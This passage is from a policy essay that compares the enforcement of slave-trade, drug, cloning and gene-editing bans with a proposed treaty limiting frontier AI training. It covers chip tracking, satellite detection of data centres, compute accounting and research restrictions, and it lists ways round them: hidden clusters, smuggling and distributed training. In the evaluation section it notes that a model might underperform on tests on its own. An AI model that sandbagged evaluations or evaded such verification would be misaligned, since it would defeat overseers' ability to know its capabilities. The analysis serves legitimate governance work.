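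In 1845 Brazil declared that its treaty with Britain had lapsed. Parliament replied with the Aberdeen Act, which authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slavers without Brazil's consent. Many in Britain had lost patience with the patrols by then. In early 1850 William Hutt, an MP who had led an inquiry into the patrols, proposed ending them, but the Commons voted him down. Later that year the navy seized slave ships in Brazilian waters. In September Brazil passed a new law against the slave trade and enforced it. The number of enslaved people landed in Brazil fell from roughly 50,000 a year in the late 1840s to about 3,000 in 1851.

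Hutt's case was reasonable given the evidence he had, since more than forty years of patrols at sea had not come close to ending the slave trade. Two years later, the evidence would have supported a very different conclusion, because Brazil had begun to police its own ports.

Kaufmann and Pape's estimate that direct British efforts eliminated about 80 per cent of the slave trade can be reconciled with Gwee and Tan's result because the two measure different things. Gwee and Tan separate the effect of patrols from that of changes in demand, while Kaufmann and Pape count all the ways in which Britain helped to end the trade. They treat Brazil's decision to enforce its ban in 1850, and Cuba's in 1867, as results of British coercion, and attribute the remaining 20 per cent to independent French and American decisions. Warships could therefore have had little effect when they chased slavers off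 the African coast but a large effect when they threatened a government that controlled the market.

The 80 per cent figure gives Britain generous credit because it leaves Brazil almost no independent part in the decision. Historians also point to Brazilian fears of slave revolts, and to a yellow fever epidemic in 1849–50 that many people blamed on slave ships. Wills thinks the trade's end owed more to changing opinion about enforcing the laws than to the squadron. But Brazil had neglected its own ban for nineteen years before British warships entered its harbours, so their arrival probably made a real difference.

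### Why visible drug crops survived

Drug crops can be hard to suppress even when they are easy to locate. Coca and opium poppies grow in open fields, and UNODC uses satellites to find them. In Afghanistan, the area under poppy rose from 64,000 hectares in 1998 to 224,000 in 2014. The United States had spent more than $6 billion on counternarcotics there since 2001, yet Ekici reports that the authorities eradicated only about 1 per cent of the poppy fields in 2014.

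The authorities in Afghanistan knew where the poppy fields were but often could not, or would not, destroy them. Warlords who had fought beside American forces held government posts and protected the trade. Farmers and traffickers bribed or threatened eradication teams. American commanders objected to using soldiers to destroy poppy, partly because farmers who lost their crops might support the Taliban. If every farmer faced the same 1 per cent chance of losing a crop, with no further penalty, the expected loss was only 1 per cent of the harvest. Poppy paid far too well for that to deter farmers, and those who lost a field could plant another the following year.

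Serious local pressure usually moved cultivation elsewhere, a pattern known as the balloon effect because squeezing one part of a balloon makes another swell. Ekici found that when enforcement reduced coca growing in Colombia, production rose sharply in Peru and Bolivia. Colombian cultivation later recovered and reached a record in 2023.

Land did not limit this movement. Nadelmann (1991), in *Drug Prohibition in the United States*, cites an estimate that coca could grow on about 2.5 million square miles of South America. Farmers were using fewer than 700, or less than 0.03 per cent. Felbab-Brown, in *Improving Supply-Side Policies*, calls coca and opium "footloose industries" because they require little capital and only simple, well-known techniques. In her account, supply has recovered within two years of suppression in producing countries.

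Traffickers can also respond to enforcement by switching to a different drug. Nadelmann, who later led the main American organisation campaigning against drug prohibition, wrote that American interdiction had succeeded only with marijuana. Marijuana was easier for border agents to find because it is bulky for its value, and stronger enforcement appeared to raise its price. American growers then expanded production, and many international traffickers seem to have moved to cocaine, which is more dangerous and much easier to hide.

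Synthetic drugs require no visible crop. With the right chemicals, chemists can make amphetamines, ecstasy or fentanyl in a small building almost anywhere. The Netherlands and Belgium became leading sources of ecstasy, though neither is a lawless country. Ekici reports that the number of known new psychoactive substances rose from 126 to 450 between 2009 and 2014, as producers invented alternatives to listed drugs. Felbab-Brown reports that some users in Burma and Laos switched to home-made synthetics after governments suppressed traditional drugs, and that the synthetics were often worse for their health.

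A few governments have largely suppressed drug crops. Mao's government nearly eliminated opium poppy in China in the 1950s and 1960s, with extreme brutality. In Thailand, three decades of rural development and rapid economic growth gave farmers other ways to earn a living, and poppy cultivation fell from 17,920 hectares in the mid-1960s to 209 in 2012. Afghan poppy cultivation fell by about 95 per cent in the year after the Taliban's ban of April 2022 and was still low in 2025.

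Felbab-Brown argues that nationwide eradication requires a government to control its whole territory, know where growers are moving and stay long enough to prevent replanting. The government must also either sustain repression or provide alternative livelihoods that already work. The Taliban had the control that earlier Afghan governments lacked, but growers mostly had no such alternatives. These successes were limited to individual countries. Myanmar overtook Afghanistan as the largest opium producer in 2023, and traffickers still moved synthetic drugs and foreign opiates through Thailand after its poppy fields had almost gone.

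Prices help show whether local successes reduced the wider supply. Felbab-Brown reports that the American retail price of heroin fell from $1,896 a gram in 1981 to $408 in 2011, before adjusting for inflation. The price of cocaine fell by almost three quarters over the same period. She accepts that prices might have fallen further without enforcement, so these figures alone cannot prove that eradication was useless. But they do show that it failed to make drugs scarce in the countries that paid for much of it.

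### When tougher enforcement enlarges the business

Economists can explain part of this failure without assuming corruption or incompetence. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, start from a competitive market in which enforcement raises suppliers' costs. Suppliers then raise their prices, and buyers purchase less. The elasticity of demand measures how much less. If it is −0.5, a 1 per cent rise in price reduces purchases by about half a per cent. Demand is inelastic when purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises, and elastic when they fall by a larger one.

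For small changes, the model gives this relationship between suppliers' costs and total spending on the drug:

Δ*R* = (1 + *ε*)Δ*c*

Here Δ*R* is the percentage change in spending, *ε* is the elasticity and Δ*c* is the percentage change in unit costs. If *ε* is −0.5, which Becker and colleagues consider about right for drugs, enforcement that raises costs by 10 per cent reduces consumption by about 5 per cent and raises spending by about 5 per cent. Competition leaves suppliers with no excess profit on average, so the extra spending goes into producing, smuggling and hiding drugs and absorbing losses.

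The problem is clearer with larger reductions in sales. Suppose buyers purchase 100 kilograms of a drug at $1,000 a kilogram, spending $100,000. If demand has a constant elasticity of −0.5, the price must rise to $4,000 a kilogram to halve sales, and buyers then spend $200,000 on 50 kilograms. The table extends the calculation to a 90 per cent reduction and compares the results with those for more elastic demand.

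| Elasticity of demand | Price needed to halve sales | Total spending then | Price needed to cut sales by 90% | Total spending then |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | $4,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| −1.5 | $1,587 | $79,000 | $4,642 | $46,000 |

Elasticity is unlikely to stay the same in any real market while the price rises a hundredfold, since buyers would run out of money or find something else, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact sums. A modest price rise can drive away most buyers and shrink the trade's income when they have good substitutes, but without substitutes, enforcement must become extremely severe before the activity becomes rare, and that enforcement increases the reward for anyone who can evade it.

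The model also shows why seizures alone rarely stop a trade. Suppose a unit costs $100 to grow, move and hide, police catch one unit in five, and each capture brings a $200 penalty. For every five units sent, the trafficker spends $500 on supply and $200 on the penalty, and has four left to sell, so he breaks even at $175 a unit. If customers will pay that, he can lose a fifth of his goods indefinitely and stay in business. Slave traders made much the same calculation when they lost ships to the navy.

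Enforcement near the source has even less effect on the final price. Nadelmann put the export price of cocaine at about 4 per cent of its American retail price in the 1980s. If eradication doubled the export price and traffickers passed on the increase dollar for dollar, the retail price would rise by about 4 per cent. At a price elasticity of −0.5, consumption would fall by about 2 per cent. For heroin, whose export price was less than 1 per cent of its retail price, consumption would fall by less than 0.5 per cent. Both falls would be larger if traffickers added a percentage mark-up at each stage.

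Becker and colleagues argue that if demand is inelastic and an extra unit still has some positive value to society, a ban is not worth enforcing, even when enforcement costs the government nothing. They also argue that a tax on legal sales could reduce consumption more than the best level of enforcement. The argument is much weaker for the slave trade, since each additional voyage did enormous net harm. A tax would also have allowed voyages to continue, whereas the abolitionists wanted to end them all.

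The basic model's other important limit is its assumption that suppliers can replace whatever they lose at a constant unit cost. This is roughly true for coca growers, who have millions of square miles available, but much less accurate when production depends on an input that only a few companies can make and others would need years to copy. A government that controls such an input can directly reduce the quantity produced, however much buyers are willing to pay, though high prices will encourage smuggling and new producers. Advanced AI chips may be such an input.

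## Computing power as the scarce and visible input to frontier AI

AI chips are now scarcer and more visible than any input to the drug trade. A company training a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips that only a handful of firms can make, housed in a building that uses as much electricity as a town. It is less certain that governments could use this dependence to suppress frontier training, because algorithms keep improving and customers already own millions of chips.

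### From lithography machine to data centre

AI chips come from a long supply chain with very few firms at several stages. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes this concentration, and Scher and colleagues give similar figures for 2025.

1. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. It has no competitor.
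2. TSMC of Taiwan uses these machines to make the processors. It has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced ones, and probably only two or three plants could run the process behind most AI chips in 2025.
3. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.
4. TSMC joins the processor and memory in a single package. No other firm can do this at a comparable scale.
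5. Manufacturers build the finished chips, most of which Nvidia designed, into servers. Data centre operators then supply the power, cooling and fast network connections.

With so few plants, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its destination. The MIRI draft would require them to do so, and any plant they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap yearly output to keep members from building up spare capacity to use after leaving. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such controls to be technically sufficient today, since nobody could build a frontier chip factory in secret.

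Their assessment deliberately leaves out the politics of the supply chain, which are more difficult. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims and which could not easily sign a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China also has its own chipmakers, whose products are less advanced. Inspectors could monitor their plants if China signed. Otherwise, controls on ASML and TSMC would slow Chinese developers but probably not stop them.

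Tracking new chips would soon cover much of the world's supply because output is growing fast. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by the research group Epoch AI, shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that rate continued, chips sold in the first year of tracking would make up about 60 per cent of all the AI computing power sold by the end of that year. But the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total, so the draft also requires governments to find chips sold before tracking began.

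### Large sites and small ones

An H100 uses about 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment bring the total to roughly a kilowatt, so ten thousand of them need about 10 megawatts. The largest sites need far more. The campus that developers began building for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, enough for more than a million H100s. Sites like this need substations, high-voltage lines and large cooling plants, all of which are visible in commercial satellite images.

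Smaller sites are harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than public researchers, but the operators in this test were not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could completely rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think a site with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

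Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue the largest AI data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the catalogued sites hold only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, partly because Epoch looked only for large sites that public evidence could confirm. Ownership is easier to trace than location. Epoch linked 15.7 million chips to particular companies and attributed another 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Most of these chips are probably doing ordinary work, but a treaty's inspectors would have to confirm this.

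### The MIRI draft's limits in chips and days

Besides banning training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requiring monitoring of runs above 10<sup>22</sup>, the MIRI draft bans post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. It also prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or chips of equivalent power, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that 16 is twice the number the book called clearly safe.

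These limits are well below the size of the largest training runs, which have probably exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The ban would begin at a hundredth of that size. More permissive plans by Miotti and by Aguirre, both included in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, would not ban a run outright until 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models from runs of the same size.

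The time a run takes is

*t* = *F* / (*N* × *r*)

where *F* is the number of operations in the run, *N* is the number of chips and *r* is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so a reasonable illustrative value for *r* is 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum. A thousand chips then need 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Sixteen chips need about five years.

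The table applies the same formula to each of the draft's training limits. The second column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard an undeclared cluster would be to find.

| H100s | Finding the cluster | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> (monitored) | Time to 10<sup>23</sup> (post-training ban) | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> (training ban) |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | Easy | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |
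| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100 | Difficult | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 16 | Difficult | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues assume that each chip runs about two and a half times faster than this, because it uses less precise arithmetic and wastes less time. By their estimate, 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring limit and two years to reach the level at which training is banned. They think two years is impractical enough to deter most people.

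The table shows that satellites might miss a cluster of 1,000 chips, which could break the draft's training ban within a month. If someone secretly assembled 10,000 chips, just 1 per cent of the million that may be unaccounted for, they could break it in three days. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking the chips and using searches for secret buildings as a backup.

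### Checking where chips are and what they do

Scher and Thiergart, both then at MIRI, studied mechanisms for three tasks: locating chips, showing that a known cluster is not running a large training job, and checking that evaluations of a model are genuine. They assumed the cheater would be a government willing to spend billions of dollars. They rated each mechanism's feasibility and estimated how long it would take to develop. The table gives a selection.

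| Task | Mechanism | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Locate chips | Register of owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Locate chips | Inspectors count chips in person | High | Under 1 year |
| Locate chips | Chips prove their location remotely | High | 2–4 years |
| Rule out a large run | Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Rule out a large run | Account for all computing time | Medium | Under 1 year |
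| Rule out a large run | Repeat samples of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Rule out a large run | Secure monitoring device beside each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Check evaluations | Developer reports its own results | High | Under 1 year |
| Check evaluations | Prove that the tested model is the one in use | Medium | 1–4 years |

A high rating means only that people could build the mechanism. Self-reported evaluations score high, for example, but Scher and Thiergart say these evaluations provide very little confidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates confidence separately for methods of locating chips. It rates confidence as high for on-site inspections, which are established but invasive, and medium for remote video inspections.

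Remote location checks could also give high confidence without an inspector entering the building. Several servers at known locations signal a chip and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. The method is new and works only if each chip can prove its identity with a secret key that nobody can extract. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a determined government.

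Once inspectors have located a cluster, they must find out what it is doing, which is difficult because training a model and answering users' questions use the same basic arithmetic. In compute accounting, the operator declares what the chips did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the two sides check whether the unverified remainder is large enough for a banned run. At the rate used above, 10,000 chips perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a month, so the operator must account for 90 per cent of them to rule out a run of 10<sup>24</sup>. If the run could be spread over a year, the operator must account for more than 99 per cent. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and give an example in which this adds 50 per cent to the operations the declared job required. Ordinary inefficiency could therefore be much larger than the permitted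 error.

Restricting the connections between chips avoids some of this bookkeeping. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, whereas a model answering questions can run on a few dozen. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, allow only slow links between groups, and check compliance with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if a treaty is needed soon. It would not be enough alone at the MIRI draft's low limit, since a single group of 128 chips could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven and a half months. It could also interfere with permitted services that handle images or video.

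Researchers are still working on less intrusive methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enter and leave a cluster, as evidence of how its chips were used. The proposal does not cover undeclared chips, so it addresses cheating at known sites but not the existence of secret ones. If no method gave enough assurance, the draft would require operators to switch off their chips, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed off. This would certainly work, but it would also shut down useful services.

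Large data centres are few enough to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate from 2023 of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, only some of which contain AI chips. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The monitoring technology for chips is less ready. A year after Scher and Thiergart's report, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure monitoring mechanisms built into chips, and still expected them to take two to five years.

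### Testing the right model

A treaty might also rely on evaluations, which measure what a model can do. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would use them to decide whether the training limits needed lowering. The developer would have to prove that the model under test was the one it had trained or deployed, without revealing the weights. A chip with a sealed computing area could produce a digital fingerprint each time the model ran, and matching fingerprints would show that the models were the same.

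Scher and Thiergart think engineers have almost solved this problem in principle, though existing chips may not be secure enough. Designing a test that reveals everything a model can do is much harder. Developers might make a model underperform on the test, or the model might do so on its own. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to rule this out for sufficiently advanced AI, which is a major weakness in a treaty banning such systems.

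### Better algorithms and falling limits

The limits on chips and operations would lose their effect if developers learned to get the same capabilities from less computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites better filtering of training data as one innovation that makes this possible. Scher and colleagues use an average threefold reduction per year in the computing power needed. At that rate, a treaty would have to cut its 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to keep the same capabilities out of reach. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so some gaming computers would exceed the limit a year or two later.

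Newer estimates are mostly higher and vary widely. The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today to need only 10<sup>24</sup>.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Time to fall from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average used by Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
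| The same work, most efficient models | 9-fold | 2.1 years |
| MIRI, median across capability levels | 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The uncertainty is larger than the table suggests, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a range of 1- to 50-fold around its central estimate. MIRI's figures come from its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least computing power any developer has needed to match a given level of capability. The 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights. Developers catching up can also copy published methods and learn from stronger models, so a halt at the frontier would probably slow them too.

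Small clusters may benefit less from new methods than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older language models with newer designs. In tiny training runs, the innovations it tested cut the computing power needed by a combined factor of about eight. At roughly 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut it by an estimated factor of 352 by itself. If later innovations follow the same pattern, limiting the size of training runs would also deny developers much of the benefit of better algorithms.

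The falling price of using AI is a separate trend. It can fall because chips become cheaper, companies compete harder or a small model learns to do what once took a large one. None of this necessarily makes the original model cheaper to train. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the efficiency gains in running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes its result as about threefold a year and lists it with two similar estimates, including Epoch AI's finding that the computing power needed for training halves about every eight months. Although these two figures are close, the first is for running models and Epoch AI's is for training them.

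Frontier AI projects are becoming easier to detect. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold a year. The most advanced projects therefore need ever larger sites. At the same time, capabilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier become available to groups with far fewer chips.

### Other ways around the limits

Distributed training links chips at several sites to train one model. If it works well, a treaty cannot safely ignore small data centres, and Scher and Thiergart warn that governments might have to monitor sites with only hundreds or a few thousand chips. The technique already works at modest scale. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion weights on machines spread across three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, above the MIRI draft's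 threshold for monitoring but below its threshold for a ban. The draft would also restrict research on such methods.

Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that "reasoning" models, which do this, improved two to three times faster than other models. Some of the gain may have come from extra training, since developers made both changes at about the same time. The extra training would count towards the draft's limits but the longer working time would not, a weakness that Scher and colleagues acknowledged.

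Scher and colleagues were confident that the draft would suffice partly because they judged in August 2025 that existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgment is now out of date, given METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. Inspectors would therefore have to check whether anyone was training new models and also monitor what existing ones were being used for, which Scher and colleagues considered much harder.

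Smuggling is another weakness. American controls on chip exports to China have already created an illegal market. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced a case against a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. At 2025 prices that would buy roughly 5,000 H100s, which could reach the draft's threshold for banned training in about six days. A treaty that included China would remove the largest source of demand for smuggled chips, but every country outside the treaty would still have a reason to buy them.

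Published models are even harder to control because anyone can copy their weights. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and several, including DeepSeek-R1, were free to download. The draft would leave these models in circulation and rely on its ban on post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to stop people from improving them substantially. The limit on chips would not fully enforce that ban. On the draft's own assumptions, someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could break it in about ten weeks.

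### Why the draft also restricts research

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think a ban would fail without it. Steady improvements in algorithms would make any limit on computing power obsolete within years, and a single breakthrough could do so suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer delivered about two years of normal progress at once. Using the 352-fold figure, it would be more than five years. A completely different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

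The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on distributed training and better AI chips. A research division of the treaty's technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned work.

Controlling chips would not enforce these rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, half of what the draft would let anyone keep unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find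 out which are useful.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or make violations less likely. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are probably the most useful against secret projects. One possible template is an American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At known AI companies, software could scan code and the work of AI models for banned research, and alert human inspectors only when it found something suspicious. Inspectors could also review training runs at monitored sites for unfamiliar methods, which would make it harder to use the results of secret research on a large scale.

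Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is a fairly small number to watch. Scher also guesses that criminal penalties would reduce the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, training efficiency would grow by about 12 per cent a year instead of tripling. The hundredfold fall in training compute in the table above would then take 42 years instead of four, which is close to the decades of delay that Scher and colleagues want.

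The estimate assumes that people do the research, but Scher expects AI systems to do much of it, and perhaps all, by the time a treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but few experts, so fewer people could inform on it. Although Scher helped write the MIRI draft, he is unsure overall how easily governments could verify a research ban. He considers unknown data centres the hardest problem, and he also warns that governments could misuse verification tools for surveillance and repression.

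### Frontier training against each condition

The conditions that made older bans easier or harder to enforce apply very differently to large training runs than to research on a few chips.

| Condition | Frontier training | Research and training on a few chips |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and skill | Strongly favours suppression | Favours it only while human experts are needed |
| Concealment | Favours suppression at the largest sites, less so near 10,000 chips | Counts against suppression |
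| Reporting | Moderately favours suppression | Favours it weakly |
| Demand | Counts strongly against suppression | Counts against suppression |
| Lawful substitute | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat |

Frontier training requires resources more like those for building a slave ship than those for growing coca, and its suppliers are more concentrated than shipbuilders ever were. The difficulty of hiding dangerous training helps enforcers only while that training needs a large site. If the computing power required keeps falling, even at the lowest rate in the table, enforcers could lose this advantage within several years, which is why the research restrictions are so important to the draft.

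Violations of a ban would be more likely to be reported than drug trafficking, where almost everyone involved wants secrecy. A large training project involves engineers, builders, electricity companies and chip suppliers, any of whom might talk, and rival companies would want to expose a violator. But unlike piracy, a violation would have no immediate victim to complain. Existing models would remain a lawful substitute for most everyday purposes, though not for people who wanted abilities those models lack.

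Strong demand for computing power is the clearest reason to think suppression would be difficult. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Buyers this determined would pay a great deal for smuggled chips, so a ban would have to keep chips out of their reach before better algorithms made a small number enough to develop superintelligence.

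## Bans on human cloning and germline editing

Cloning a person or editing an embryo takes human eggs, a good microscope, ordinary laboratory supplies and a fertility clinic. No small group of suppliers controls these things, and a laboratory doing the work looks like any other, so both activities resemble AI research on a few chips more than a large training run. Many governments also outlawed them before anyone could do them well, as campaigners now want governments to do with superintelligence. As far as anyone knows, no cloned human exists, and only three children have been born from edited embryos.

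### Cloning after Dolly

Dolly the sheep was born near Edinburgh in July 1996, and the Roslin Institute announced her birth the following February. Its scientists had made her a genetic copy of an adult ewe by putting the nucleus of a cell from the ewe's udder into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. They needed 277 such eggs to get one lamb, but the method might work in humans, and President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within weeks of the announcement. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened a protocol for signature that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It took effect in March 2001, but only for the states that ratified it, which do not include Britain or Germany.

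Britain relied on its 1990 embryo law until November 2001, when the High Court ruled that a cloned embryo fell outside the statute's definition of an embryo. Parliament closed the gap within weeks by passing the Human Reproductive Cloning Act. The US House of Representatives voted twice to ban all human cloning, but the Senate never agreed.

France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty on human cloning in 2001. Governments broadly agreed that nobody should make cloned babies, but they disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists would make a cloned embryo, take stem cells from it after a few days and never implant it. Researchers hoped to use the cells to grow tissue that matched a patient. Taking the cells destroys the embryo, and some governments thought this was at least as wrong as cloning a baby. The United States also argued that once laboratories held cloned embryos, nobody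 could reliably stop someone from implanting one.

The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists the sponsors of two rival proposals that existed by autumn 2003. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other states wanted to ban all human cloning. Belgium, China, Japan, Britain and ten others wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each country decide whether to allow cloning for research. That November, Iran proposed a two-year delay on behalf of the Islamic states. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. All 14 sponsors of the narrower proposal voted for the delay, presumably because they preferred no treaty to the wider one.

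Governments gave up on a treaty on human cloning and settled for a declaration, which the General Assembly adopted in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to outlaw human cloning of every kind "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life (United Nations, *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly*, 2005). A government that approved of research cloning could read that wording as not covering it. Britain did not read it that way. BioNews' *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reported that Britain would vote against the declaration because it called for a ban on all forms of cloning. Only 44 per cent of UN members voted for the declaration, and it is not legally binding.

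Few would have opposed a treaty that banned only the cloning of babies, but the attempt to agree on one failed because many of its natural supporters insisted on banning an earlier step as well. The MIRI draft also restricts earlier steps, so it could split its supporters in the same way. Its drafters have a stronger reason to insist on those restrictions, though, because they fear that a ban on the finished system alone would come too late.

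### He Jiankui and the first edited children

Gene editing changes the DNA in living cells. The best-known tool, CRISPR, developed in 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the sequence changes when the cell repairs the cut. Doctors use CRISPR to treat sickle cell disease by editing a patient's blood stem cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Germline editing alters an embryo, egg or sperm, so any resulting child carries the change and can pass it on.

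The first international summit on human gene editing, held in Washington in December 2015, concluded that it would be irresponsible to make edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to it. The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets very similar conditions.

In November 2018, as the second summit opened in Hong Kong, He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already safely prevent him from passing it to a child. A third edited child was born later. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade the procedure but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged He with illegal medical practice. He served three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000, according to Scientific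 American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. China then amended its criminal law so that implanting an edited or cloned embryo carries a sentence of up to seven years in prison.

The scientific profession did not stop He. Several scientists abroad knew of his plans or of the pregnancy, and some objected privately, but none went public. The world found out only when he was ready to announce his results. His punishment seems to have discouraged others. An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society describes scientists who privately favour embryo editing but are mostly too timid to speak up.

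Scientists disagreed about what to do next. In March 2019, CRISPR specialists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on making gene-edited children and for an international governance framework (Genetic Literacy Project, *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing*, 2019). The following year, an international commission set out conditions under which the practice might become acceptable. Both groups focused on timing and governance, and neither asked for a permanent ban.

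### Companies that want to edit embryos

In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project, the first to say publicly that it planned to make gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). The company closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. Origin Genomics aims to prove that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks, according to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, September 2026). Two other start-ups, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, have similar ambitions.

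The main American barrier to germline editing is a clause of about 100 words in federal spending bills. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that Congress has included the same clause every year for about a decade. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would use edited embryos, and it would lapse if Congress left it out once. Companies might also go abroad. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

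In May 2025 three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on germline editing, and they repeated the call in November. They want stronger laws, and they also want to deny funding and academic rewards to scientists who do unsanctioned work and restrict their access to equipment and materials (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). These measures would create a chokepoint in a field where patents now provide only a weak one. The Broad Institute, which licenses several of the best editing tools, forbids germline use in its written licences, but universities don't need a written licence to use the tools for internal research.

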